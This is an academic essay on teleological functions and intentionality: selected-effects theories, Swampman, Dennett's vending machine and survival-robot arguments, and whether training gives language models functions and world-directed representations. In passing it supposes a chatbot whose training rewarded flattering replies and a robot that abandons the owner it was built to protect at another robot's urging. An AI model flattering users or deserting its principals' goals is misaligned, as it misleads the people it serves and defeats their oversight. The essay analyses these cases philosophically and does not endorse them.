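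Another criticism is that the generalized theory allows one thing to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, but in a person addicted to cocaine, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts this and points out that the traditional theory has the same consequence, because selection among groups can favour one effect of a trait while selection among individuals favours the opposite.

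Roloff defends the traditional theory by replying that derived proper functions can already account for these cases. Garson grants that they could, but he finds it cumbersome to deny functions to things that don't reproduce and then restore them in another way. Roloff answers that nothing has been added, because matching a dance to a place is an ordinary function for selection to produce. The same reasoning extends to thoughts about things that played no part in human evolution. If people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they come across, a person who first hears about democracy acquires a concept with the function of collecting information about democracy. A learned skill or idea therefore often has a function on both theories, but they differ over whether that function comes from the learning or from the mechanism that does the learning.

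### Swampman

Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske, among others, have used functions to explain intentionality. Roughly, a brain state is about something because of its function, or the function of the system that uses it. If the functions come from selection, a thought can be about the world without getting its meaning from anyone else's thoughts. But both the functions and the meaning then depend on history.

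In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding in a swamp and happening to form an exact physical duplicate of him, Swampman. Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history, so on a selected-effects theory his heart is not for pumping blood. On the theories of meaning that build on it, he has no beliefs or desires. Boorse had used a similar example against Wright in 1976, with a population of rabbits that come together by accident.

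Millikan accepts that an accidental double has no purposes. She compares it to fool's gold, which people who know what "gold" means may still mistake for gold. The double shows all the usual marks of purpose, but these are only signs of it, as turning litmus paper red is only a sign of acidity. Inferring functions from appearances has always worked because nothing so complicated has ever arisen without a history of selection. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that the double has purposes by imagining a duplicate of his old car that a storm assembles in a junkyard. Its "fuel gauge" does not move when the tank fills. The gauge is not broken, though we may be inclined to say so, because nobody designed it to do anything.

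These replies are more convincing about hearts and fuel gauges than about minds. Many philosophers find it plausible that a being's conscious experience depends only on its physical state at that moment. If they are right, Swampman has the same sensation of red that Davidson would have had. It then presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and a mental state of that kind is already about something. Some defenders of the historical view, including Dretske, respond that consciousness depends on more than present physical state, so Swampman is not conscious either. Others could say that his mental state is neither true nor false. Accepting either answer means giving up something that was plausible before the theory was proposed.

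Swampman also differs from fool's gold in a practical way, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing it, but no test on Swampman's body would show that he lacked a past. Nor would we need to know his history to predict whether he would walk around a fallen tree to reach the door. He might therefore have goals even if none of his parts has a function. Philosophers who define functions by what a thing does to keep itself going, rather than by selection, could say that his heart has a function too.

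### What the frog's eye is for

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot determine whether the frog's visual system is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. If the two nearly always go together where frogs live, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The distinction matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. Snapping at a pellet is an error if the detector is for flies, but not if it is for small dark moving things.

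As with the thumping heart, part of the answer is that two effects can always occur together although only one of them causes a trait to spread. But this does not settle the frog's case, because frogs caught food by detecting small dark moving things, so both effects helped the trait to spread. Neander gives another example, a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape lets the blood take up more oxygen, so the antelope can climb to higher ground, find richer pasture and resist disease better. Each step helped the gene to spread, so there is some case for calling each one the gene's function.

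Millikan and Neander disagree about what the signal from the frog's eye means. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. The prey-catching system fed earlier frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so she takes the signal to mean that frog food is there. Neander looks at what the visual system can respond to. It has never been sensitive to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the signal to mean that something small, dark and moving is there. On her view the frog is right about the pellet, but it could still be wrong about other things. For example, frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand.

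Paul Pietroski, a philosopher of mind and language, imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy it, and every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly approach a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of snorf. Millikan accepts this implication of her theory. She asks how else an animal could represent something as food, given that nobody can see nourishment.

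The flag case seems to support Neander's view, at least for predicting what a kimu will do somewhere new. Papineau, by contrast, thinks there is no definite answer for a creature without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett sees nothing wrong with that. On any of these views, knowing that selection produced a detector is not enough to say what it detects. The same question arises for a classifier that picks out cows by the grass under their feet.

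### Goblot on design as selection

Philosophers usually credit Neander and Millikan, writing in the 1980s, with the selected-effects theory. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds an early version in two papers that the French philosopher Goblot published in 1899 and 1900. Goblot noticed that a blood cell binds both oxygen and carbon monoxide, but that physiologists call only binding oxygen a function, because they think the cell is made for it. He argued that natural selection explains how a cell can be made for something without a maker.

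Goblot then went further than most of his successors by treating intelligent design as another kind of selection. On his account, every possibility is tried in nature, and the best one survives. A designer tries the possibilities in thought, which takes less time and fewer resources, and then makes the one that seems best. In Garson's translation, design is "a sort of selection, which operates between ideas". If Goblot was right, intention-based functions are a special case of selected effects, and a corkscrew is for opening bottles in the same sense that a heart is for pumping blood.

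Garson objects that natural selection and design involve different kinds of advantage. Hearts spread because earlier hearts pumped blood. Samuel Henshall, who invented the first twist corkscrew in 1795, made it because he *expected* it to work, and an expected advantage may never arrive. His corkscrew was for opening wine bottles before it had opened any. Garson adds, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, that a God who knew at once what to create would not need to compare possibilities, yet his creations would still have functions. So even when a designer compares alternatives, the comparison is not what gives the product its function.

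The objection succeeds for the first corkscrew, but a product can get its function from both intention and selection. Suppose an inventor builds ten corkscrews, tries them all, and manufactures copies of the one that works best. The copies are for opening bottles because he intends them to be, and also, on Millikan's definition, because the one he copied opened bottles. If the factory later keeps making that model only because buyers like how it looks on a shelf, then looking good becomes one of its functions, even if the inventor never wanted it to.

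## Whether human purposes are derived too

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that human purposes are as derived as a machine's. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) first set out the view he opposes. On that view, an encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If its contents were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might feel that she was talking to someone, but the system would be "still just a tool", and its only goal, to answer our questions correctly, would come from us. A chess computer's goals of beating its opponent and hiding its plans also come from people. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

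### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett begins with a drinks machine, which is too simple for anyone to credit with a mind. When a quarter goes in, the machine's coin detector enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which loosely means that a genuine US quarter is present. If a metal slug puts the detector into state Q, the detection is a mistake.

Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two coins, so the machine still accepts both. But in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The machine's state now means something different, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

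Dennett also considers the first balboa put into the machine. If the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas, it is right to accept the coin. If the machine arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it. Even a counter showing that the machine had accepted over a million quarters would not obviously make detecting quarters its function still.

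Philosophers who believe in original intentionality, such as Searle, Fodor and Dretske, can accept all this about an artifact, but they think people are different. Suppose someone takes a man, Jones, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, and he sees one. On their view, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees one of the local animals, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett denies there is any such deeper fact about Jones or the machine.

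Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explained that he chose a trivial device because everyone would agree that its errors depend on its users' purposes. Anyone who thinks that people are different then has to say which of their features makes them so. This challenge does not prove that human purposes are derived. One could answer that Jones, unlike the detector, can learn about the two species and take back what he said.

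### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's other example comes from his essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). A man wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a hibernation capsule for about four hundred years. The capsule will need energy and protection all that time. He could keep it in one well-supplied place, like a plant, but conditions there might change. So he puts it inside a large robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger.

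The owner will be asleep, so he cannot steer the robot. Other people may have had the same idea, so the robot will have to compete with other robots and sometimes cooperate with them. It will need to work out intermediate goals for itself, some of which may take decades or be unwise. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting its owner.

On the view that Dennett opposes, all the robot's purposes are derived, however clever it is, because they come from its owner's wish to survive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies similarly, as survival machines that natural selection built for genes. Genes cannot see or plan, so bodies do this for them. Dennett concludes that we have the same relation to our genes as the robot has to its owner.

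With the step that bears on mere tools added at the end, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What the coin detector's states mean depends on what people want the machine for.
2. If the believers in original intentionality are right, the same is true of every artifact, however sophisticated. The robot therefore has only derived purposes.
3. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes, as the owner designed the robot to preserve him.
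4. Human purposes are therefore derived too.
5. Human purposes are nevertheless real, since people want things and act to get them.
6. So a system can have goals of its own even if something else designed it.

If this argument is sound, being designed by something else does not by itself prevent a system from having its own goals, because it would prevent us from having them too. The argument does not show that any particular machine has goals, since thermostats are also designed. There may be other reasons to deny that the robot has goals, such as that it is not conscious.

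Someone who finds step 4 absurd could reject step 2, but would then admit that an artifact can have purposes nobody gave it. Defenders of the mere-tool argument therefore do better to argue against step 3.

### Searle and Fodor on the missing designer

Searle holds that nobody confers intentionality on a conscious person. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014), he says money, marriage and universities exist only because of people's attitudes. Conscious minds create such things, but consciousness does not depend on anyone's attitude to it.

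Searle also denies that evolution supplies a purpose for humans to inherit. A plant turns its leaves towards the sun because of how it secretes auxin, a growth hormone. Plants that do this are more likely to survive, but on his reading of Darwin, survival is "just something that happens" and not the plant's goal. If so, nothing in the human case corresponds to the robot's owner, who wanted to live, because genes and natural selection don't want anything.

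Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objected that if Searle is right and things in biology have functions only relative to what people value, then aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not. On this view, a biologist who says that eagles' wings are adaptations for flight is no closer to the truth than one who calls them display racks for feathers.

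That is a serious problem, but it does not affect Searle's reply to the robot example. The reply requires only that natural selection has no wishes, which people who think that hearts have real functions can also accept.

It is less clear that his reply helps the mere-tool argument. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argued that standards of truth and rationality cannot be intrinsic to a system made up entirely of blind causes. Yet he held that ordinary processes in neurons cause consciousness. So on his view, a person differs from the robot in being conscious. If engineers built a conscious machine, which Searle thought possible in principle, its desires could be as original as ours.

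Fodor objects to the word "designed". In a 2008 conversation quoted by HuffPost, he complained that Darwin never got clear that "there really isn't a designer". In a passage that Steven Poole quotes on his blog, Fodor adds that there is no Mother Nature, and that we should be able to replace a scientific metaphor with a literal statement when pressed. Poole answers that biologists have long understood such language as shorthand. That may defend biologists' use of the metaphor, but it does not help Dennett, because human purposes cannot be derived from a figure of speech. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), Fodor also argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the teleology that Dennett finds in evolution.

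Dennett had tried to explain the metaphor. He accepts that natural selection has no foresight, but he thinks it differs from an engineer only in degree. Some engineers adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even brilliant ones miss good designs. He says a system that always responds to reasons in a principled way is an ideal, like a frictionless bearing, that real things only approach.

Even so, an engineer can choose a design for effects she expects it to have, whereas natural selection can favour a trait only for effects it has already had. Henshall made his corkscrew because he expected it to work. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, adds that the idea of Mother Nature's "beliefs" explains nothing, because she just does what she "desires" to do. An engineer's beliefs do explain what she builds, since if she wrongly thinks that cows live only on grass, she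 may collect the wrong photographs and build a worse classifier.

Taken literally, step 3 is therefore false. Natural selection cannot give us derived purposes in Searle's sense.

### Which conclusion does the argument need?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa distinguish four conclusions that Dennett seems to want:

- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have only derived intentionality.
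- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts.

The four claims are easy to confuse, but they do not fit together well. If nothing were about anything, humans would have neither original nor derived intentionality. And if there is no distinction between the two kinds, it makes little sense to say that humans have only one of them.

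The last claim also raises the question of where derived intentionality comes from. If every case of it comes from an earlier case, the chain must either go back forever or run in a circle. Dennett names a starting point. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes him tracing our intentionality in one place to our "selfish" genes, which he calls the "Unmeant Meaners", and in another to natural selection, whose intentionality he says is just as real. If natural selection has intentionality that it did not get from anything else, then original intentionality exists after all. If it has none, we cannot have got ours from it.

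Other philosophers who appeal to evolution avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theories that base meaning on functions mainly aim to explain original intentionality. According to *Modeling intentionality in the human brain*, Neander thinks that most intentionality comes from certain perceptual states, whose own intentionality is underived. On her account, natural selection can produce these states without having thoughts.

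Dennett also compares a shopping list on paper with one that you remember. He says that whatever stores the items in your brain has derived meaning, just as the ink does. Both lists guide your shopping, but the ink marks mean "milk" because English speakers use them that way, while nobody agreed on a convention for reading your neurons. Dennett would say that a wider set of purposes fixes the meaning in both cases. Even if he is right, those purposes could be your own rather than someone else's.

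The case against the mere-tool argument needs only the modest claim that something outside a system can explain why it has its purposes without making them any less its own. Human beings are an example, whether or not we call their purposes derived, so the case doesn't depend on any of the four conclusions.

### Nanay on what selection explains

One of Nanay's two objections to Dennett is that natural selection may not explain why any organism has the traits it has. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection only removes things. Suppose a mutation gives a mother a useful trait, her daughter inherits it, and the mother's brother, who lacks it, dies young. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death made no difference to that.

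Neander answers that selection does help explain traits when it builds on its own earlier results. For example, suppose a trait requires two mutations, each useful on its own, and the second occurs once in a million births. In a population with a million births per generation, if 1% of newborns carry the first mutation, a newborn with both will appear about once in 100 generations:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × (1/1,000,000) = 0.01 per generation

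Once selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, one will appear in about every generation. So selection can help explain both why a complicated trait arose and why it became common. Nanay does not try to settle the dispute. He grants that Dennett needs to explain only why intentionality is present in the human population, but he objects that Dennett relies on a contested claim.

His other objection would stand even if Sober were wrong. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived. When we call a computer's intentionality derived, he says, we mean that its programmer's work is enough to explain it. If someone designs a computer to do a certain calculation, that explains why this very computer has the function of doing it. But natural selection favoured your ancestors' hearts, not yours. Their history explains your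 heart's function only if your heart is the same type of thing as theirs, and Nanay finds no way of saying what makes it so that Dennett could use:

- **Function.** We could count as hearts all the things whose function is to pump blood, but that would be circular, since the function is what we want to explain.
- **Structure.** A fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
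- **Descent.** An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors does not help, because the eagle's eyes are of the same type as that amphibian's eyes. The difference is that selection went on favouring eyes for the same effect but began to favour forelimbs for a new one, so we are back to function.

The circularity in the last case may be harmless. We can trace a line of forelimbs and mark the point at which selection began to favour them for flight. Because that is a fact about past limbs, we can state it without first deciding what this eagle's wing is for. We can then class the wing with the limbs that came after that point. If this reply fails, Neander and Millikan face the same problem as Dennett, because they also need today's hearts to be of the same type as earlier ones.

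Nanay's contrast between people and computers also fits programmed machines better than trained networks. He has in mind a programmer who designs a machine to do a certain calculation, but nobody chose the calculations that a trained network's inner parts carry out. Nanay says that refuting Dennett's argument does not show that computers cannot think.

### A reformed notion of original intentionality

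The philosopher David Beisecker shares much of Dennett's outlook, including his openness to machine minds, but thinks Dennett gave up original intentionality too quickly. He would keep the notion to distinguish grades of mentality. On this view, people represent the world differently from frogs and thermostats, and calling their way of doing so "original" need not make it mysterious.

In *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, Slors (2015) proposes a related fix. He grounds all intentionality in a basic kind that a creature has whether or not anyone ascribes it, and he admits that this resembles the notion Dennett rejects.

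One test for the higher grade, which Allen discusses, is whether a system can distinguish how things seem from how they are. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone bends its coil by hand, it switches the heating on or off as though the temperature had changed. The coin detector would fail too.

Some monkeys may pass this test. Researchers put subordinate male vervets in a cage with an infant and found that the males were less aggressive when they could see the infant's mother watching through clear glass than when she was hidden behind metal or a one-way mirror. After a few experiences with the mirror, the males spent more time inspecting it than dealing with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the monkeys could tell when they only seemed to be unwatched.

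A test like this depends on what a system can do, not on who made it. An engineer could build a machine that checks its own perceptions, and the machine would pass. If passing such a test is what makes intentionality "original", an artifact can have original intentionality.

### Do the engineer's thoughts matter to the product?

The best objection to Dennett is still that engineers have thoughts and natural selection does not. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), an essay on language models, draws the same contrast as Searle. By that standard, human intentionality is not derived, because natural selection attributes nothing to anyone.

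But a goal, like a function, can be caused by people's thoughts without depending on them afterwards. The dogs that shepherds bred for herding really want to chase sheep, even when no shepherd is thinking about them. If strays happened to produce a puppy with the same genes, and it had the same upbringing, it would presumably want to chase sheep just as much. The shepherds' intentions explain why such dogs exist, but they make no difference to what such a dog pursues. Likewise, when parents try to instil a love of music in a child, the love she develops may be her own.

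One could reply that dogs and children already have wants, which breeders and parents only redirect, whereas engineers start with a machine that wants nothing. That difference may be important, but it is between living animals and machines, and it would remain even if the machine had come together by accident.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) identifies intentionality with having a finite structure, in a brain or in silicon, that generates correct and independent outputs over some range of questions. It treats the training that produced the structure as a separate question from whether the system has intentionality. The paper offers this as a competing frame, not a refutation of Searle, and someone who thinks a system's history matters could reject the definition.

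Whether a system's history matters depends partly on what we want to know. We can predict what a system will do next from its present state without knowing its past, as with Swampman. Dretske would object that a state counts as a goal only if the system acquired it by learning. But this requirement concerns what happened to the system, so an artifact could meet it or fail it regardless of what its makers intended.

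The engineer's intentions affect what counts as failure. A couple who use contraception may prevent the effect for which natural selection favoured sex, but they let nobody down, because natural selection involves no one who wanted them to have children. If the survival robot abandons the capsule to join another robot's project, its owner can fairly complain, since he built it to keep him alive, but the robot may still be pursuing the other project.

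## Whether training gives a neural network functions

Engineers' intentions set one standard for a network, and training may set another. Training keeps or changes a network's weights according to how well its outputs score, a process called *training selection*. If this process is enough like natural selection, the parts it shapes have selected-effects functions, and they keep those functions whatever the engineers later think. The mere-tool argument's claim that all of a network's purposes come from its makers and users would then be false.

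### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection works on variants that actually exist, such as the better and worse hearts in a population. Gradient descent usually works on one network. The training program calculates how slightly increasing a weight would change the loss, without building a second network to compare.

The changes also arise differently, since mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, while gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that should lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), call this the crucial disanalogy. They think it makes no difference to functions, because both processes make it clear what counts as normal performance and what does not. Suppose a slower program tried small random changes to the weights and kept only those that lowered the loss. On average, the changes it kept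 would point the same way as gradient descent's. It would be odd if this program gave the network's parts functions and gradient descent did not, so the comparison supports their view.

Gradient descent changes a weight because of a calculated effect, while the slower program first tests whether a change works. This difference is a fair objection about any single step, since Garson argued against Goblot that hearts did not spread because of an expected advantage. But if a step overshoots, the next one moves the weight back, so a weight that settles over thousands of steps does so partly because of its actual effect on the loss.

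Copying is harder to find in training. After each step, the program overwrites the old weights with the new ones. Each network has one successor, so none leaves more descendants than another. The process looks more like one animal learning than a species evolving. Selection between whole models does happen when a company trains several versions and copies the best one onto thousands of machines. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats this as a separate process, which needs its own assumptions about how models vary, pass on their features and succeed or fail.

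Weights can also last without being useful. Suppose one of a network's inputs is 0 throughout training. The gradient for that input's weight is then always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If the input is 1 after training, the weight will affect the output, but that effect is not why it lasted through training. So a weight's presence in a trained network does not show that it has a function.

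Engineers choose a network's loss, its training data and the people who rate its replies, whereas nobody chose survival as the standard by which hearts were selected. This difference does not prevent a network from having selected-effects functions, just as a shepherd's choice of which dogs to breed does not prevent the dogs' traits from having them. The scoring method engineers choose may also reward behavior they did not want. If raters preferred flattering replies, flattery may be one of a chatbot's functions even though no developer intended it.

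### Feedback instead of a population

Theories that require a population fit this process badly. Garson's requires rivals that share a resource, and a single network has none.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning in one individual can give a feature a function, as long as feedback makes the feature last because of its effects. Suppose Garson's crying infant had only one kind of cry, and used it more and more because it brought her father. Bringing him could be the cry's function on Shea's account, but not on Garson's, because the cry hasn't outlasted a rival.

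Training fits this account well, because the program strengthens whatever lowered the loss. But feedback alone can't be enough to give something a function. As a river deepens its channel, the channel carries more water, which deepens it further, yet a channel that silts up has not malfunctioned. The difference may be that a training program compares each output with a target that the output can miss, whereas a river has no target.

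In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on Shea and other philosophers who base meaning on functions. They accept that such functions depend on history, and illustrate this with a version of Swampman, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot. It would give the same replies as the chatbot, but they hold that its inner states would have no functions and represent nothing. It could acquire functions fairly quickly if someone then trained it.

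In their second case, a network goes through pre-training only and by coincidence ends up with the same weights as one that developers also fine-tuned. On their view, it has whatever functions pre-training can give but lacks those the other network got from fine-tuning. Two networks can therefore give identical replies to every prompt and still differ in what their parts are for, so examining a network's weights cannot settle which functions it has.

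### Two weights with the same history

Even a complete training history may leave a part's function unclear. Consider a network with two inputs and two weights:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Let *x*₁ be 1 if a photograph shows a cow's shape and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 if it shows grass. Every training photograph shows a cow on grass, so both inputs are always 1. The target output is also 1, meaning "cow". The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − output)², both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. With both inputs at 1, the rule for gradient descent becomes:

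new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (1 − output)

At first the output is 0, so each weight rises by 0.1. The output is then 0.2, which is 0.8 below the target, so each weight rises by another 0.08.

| Steps | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

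Each step removes a fifth of the shortfall, and the weights settle at 0.5 each. If someone then shows the network a cow on a beach, *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so the output is 0.5. That is too low if the network is for detecting cows, and too high if it is for detecting grass.

We cannot tell which from the training history. Both weights reduced the error by the same amount at every step, whereas the thumping of a heart played no part in the heart's spread. Asking what would have happened without one of the weights does not help either, because each weight on its own would have risen to 1 and done the whole job.

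The starting values do affect the output for the beach. If *w*₁ had started at 0.6 and *w*₂ at 0, the two would have shared the shortfall of 0.4 equally and ended at 0.8 and 0.2, giving an output of 0.8. But the starting values are an accident, and training did not favour 0.8 over 0.5. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would have made a difference, because the only weights that give 1 for both kinds of photograph are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.

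The two weights inside the network somewhat resemble a population sharing a limited resource, because each one's growth uses up part of the shortfall that would have raised the other. But neither weight dies out or leaves copies. Both last until the end of training, and only their values change, so it is hard to say that either has outlasted a rival.

Dalla Riva proves a general result of this kind for models that predict text. A model can treat two situations alike and still reach the lowest possible loss if and only if they give the same next-word probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training. Suppose two situations are equally likely and, in 1% of passages, each determines a different next word. A model that cannot distinguish the situations has to give each word a probability of ½ in those passages, which raises its average loss by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007.

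He infers that a preference for simple models will first remove distinctions that bring little gain. He also infers that a model can be perfect on its training text but do worse where people use it, if that use depends on a distinction the text never required. However, the theorem describes the best possible model, which gradient descent may not find.

The two-weight network responds to a mixture of cow and grass that we have no word for. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the inner states of language models may likewise represent things that do not match human concepts.

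### Predicting moves and tracking the board

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, but argue that it can have further functions that it performs by predicting words, much as the heart moves blood by contracting. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict the descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. Training may therefore favour inner states that track the world, even though the model's inputs and outputs are text.

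Their main evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules or description of the board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate classifiers. A probe receives only the numbers that Othello-GPT computes as it reads a list of moves, and uses them to classify a given square as black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

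The probe might succeed even if Othello-GPT's numbers only record the moves, because the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. So the researchers changed the numbers inside Othello-GPT to those for a slightly different board, such as one with a disc of the other colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This result matters because the network must use its inner states, not just have states that resemble the board. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a resemblance counts as representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success.

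Later researchers found that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its predictions partly by applying thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make Othello-GPT less like a mind. It matters less to whether the network's parts have functions, since a part can have a function even if the mechanism around it is untidy.

The difficulty with cows and grass also arises for Othello-GPT. An accurate list of moves fully determines the board, so a state that tracks one also tracks the other, and training on accurate lists could not favour either. Suppose a scribe writes C3 when the player has put a disc on C4, and Othello-GPT's inner states match what the scribe wrote. Those states might represent the board incorrectly, or they might represent the list correctly. If the training games had contained many such slips, training would have favoured tracking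 the board over tracking the list, because later moves would have followed the real board and a network that detected the slips would have predicted those moves better.

Othello also has strict rules, unlike most writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that pre-training probably gives language models functions concerning the world only in limited areas.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that training gives neural networks functions. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would presumably learn to predict the language well, so successful prediction does not require any connection with the world. He is right about that, but the example does not show that prediction never produces such a connection. Some process must have generated the sentences of the artificial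 language, and training may favour states that track that process. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. They found an orderly record inside the networks of how likely each hidden state was.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on fine-tuning. Suppose raters always choose the reply with more truths and fewer falsehoods. If a model offers "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, the raters choose "Canberra", and training makes answers like it more probable. Inner states that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the world. The model can still make mistakes, as a frog can snap at a pellet instead of a fly.

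Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. Models could already write impressively after pre-training alone, and he finds it odd that a small adjustment at the end should determine whether their text means anything.

They reply that a system's states can mean something whether or not the system is impressive. Simple animals have states that are about the world, and a complicated system might have none. This seems right, but Grindrod's point that fine-tuning changes little raises another problem. Developers usually limit how far fine-tuning can move a model from its earlier behaviour, so many inner states remain almost unchanged. Some of them persist because they helped the model give true answers, and others only because nothing in fine-tuning selected against them. Only the first group would have got a function from fine-tuning, and telling the two groups apart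 would take detailed study of the training.

Grindrod himself thinks a chatbot's words have meaning for another reason. Following Millikan, he says words survive because using them has benefited both speakers and hearers. A statement, for example, has the function of giving the hearer a belief. A language model produces a word because training made it sensitive to how people have used that word, so he thinks its words belong to the same lineage as ours. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, its words don't belong to that lineage, because their history has nothing to do with why they are there. He also excludes the words of a very simple program that looks only at the previous word, because it captures too little of why people use the words they do.

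On this view, the word "Paris" in a chatbot's reply can be about Paris even if nothing inside the network has the function of tracking Paris. The function belongs to the word, which had it before anyone built the chatbot. So producing meaningful sentences does not show that a chatbot has functions of its own.

### Facts and what raters believe

Raters reward answers they believe are true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that pre-trained models represent only which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

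The two-weight network shows how this could happen. Let *x*₁ now be 1 if an answer is true, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the raters believe it. While the raters believe only true answers, the weights settle at 0.5 each, and training favours neither truth nor belief. Popular falsehoods have *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, and the raters approve of them too, so their target is also 1. Once the training data includes them, the only weights that fit all the answers are *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, which means that training has favoured belief over truth where the two differ.

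How far this applies depends on how developers do the scoring. Raters who look things up will approve of fewer falsehoods. When a computer runs the code a chatbot writes, the reward depends on whether the code passes the tests, not on whether people believe it would. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot systems whose training depends on whether their movements have the right results, but they do not think that a body or a camera is enough by itself. In one earlier system, a language model broke a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. They therefore hold that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about.

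The conference paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world to understand it or deal competently with it. A chatbot that tracked only what doctors believe could still give good medical advice, at least where the doctors are right.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (issue dated 2023, published 2026) accepts that gradient descent is a kind of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the flies also suffers when its representations are wrong. With a chatbot, the raters rather than the network deal with the world. They judge a piece of text, and the network receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the network's only connection with the world is borrowed from the raters.

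Herding dogs are a problem for this argument. A dog that let sheep escape did not starve, but its owner chose another dog to breed from. Shepherds' judgments therefore shaped the herding instinct, yet the instinct still concerns sheep, so selection through someone else's judgment can produce a function that concerns the world. Unlike the chatbot, though, the dog can see the sheep. Cojocariu makes this point too, observing that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away, while a network's weights reflect only text that people wrote about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people can think about enriched uranium even though most have only heard or read about it.

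Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a chatbot to Mars. Their language soon adapts, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum, but the chatbot keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air. The chatbot's states may still have functions concerning the world, despite this dangerous advice. Penned frogs that snap at pellets also follow habits that suited another place, and we call this a mistake because their detectors have a function. The Mars example shows that a network with frozen weights can't correct itself as the settlers do, though it might give better advice if someone mentioned Mars in the prompt.

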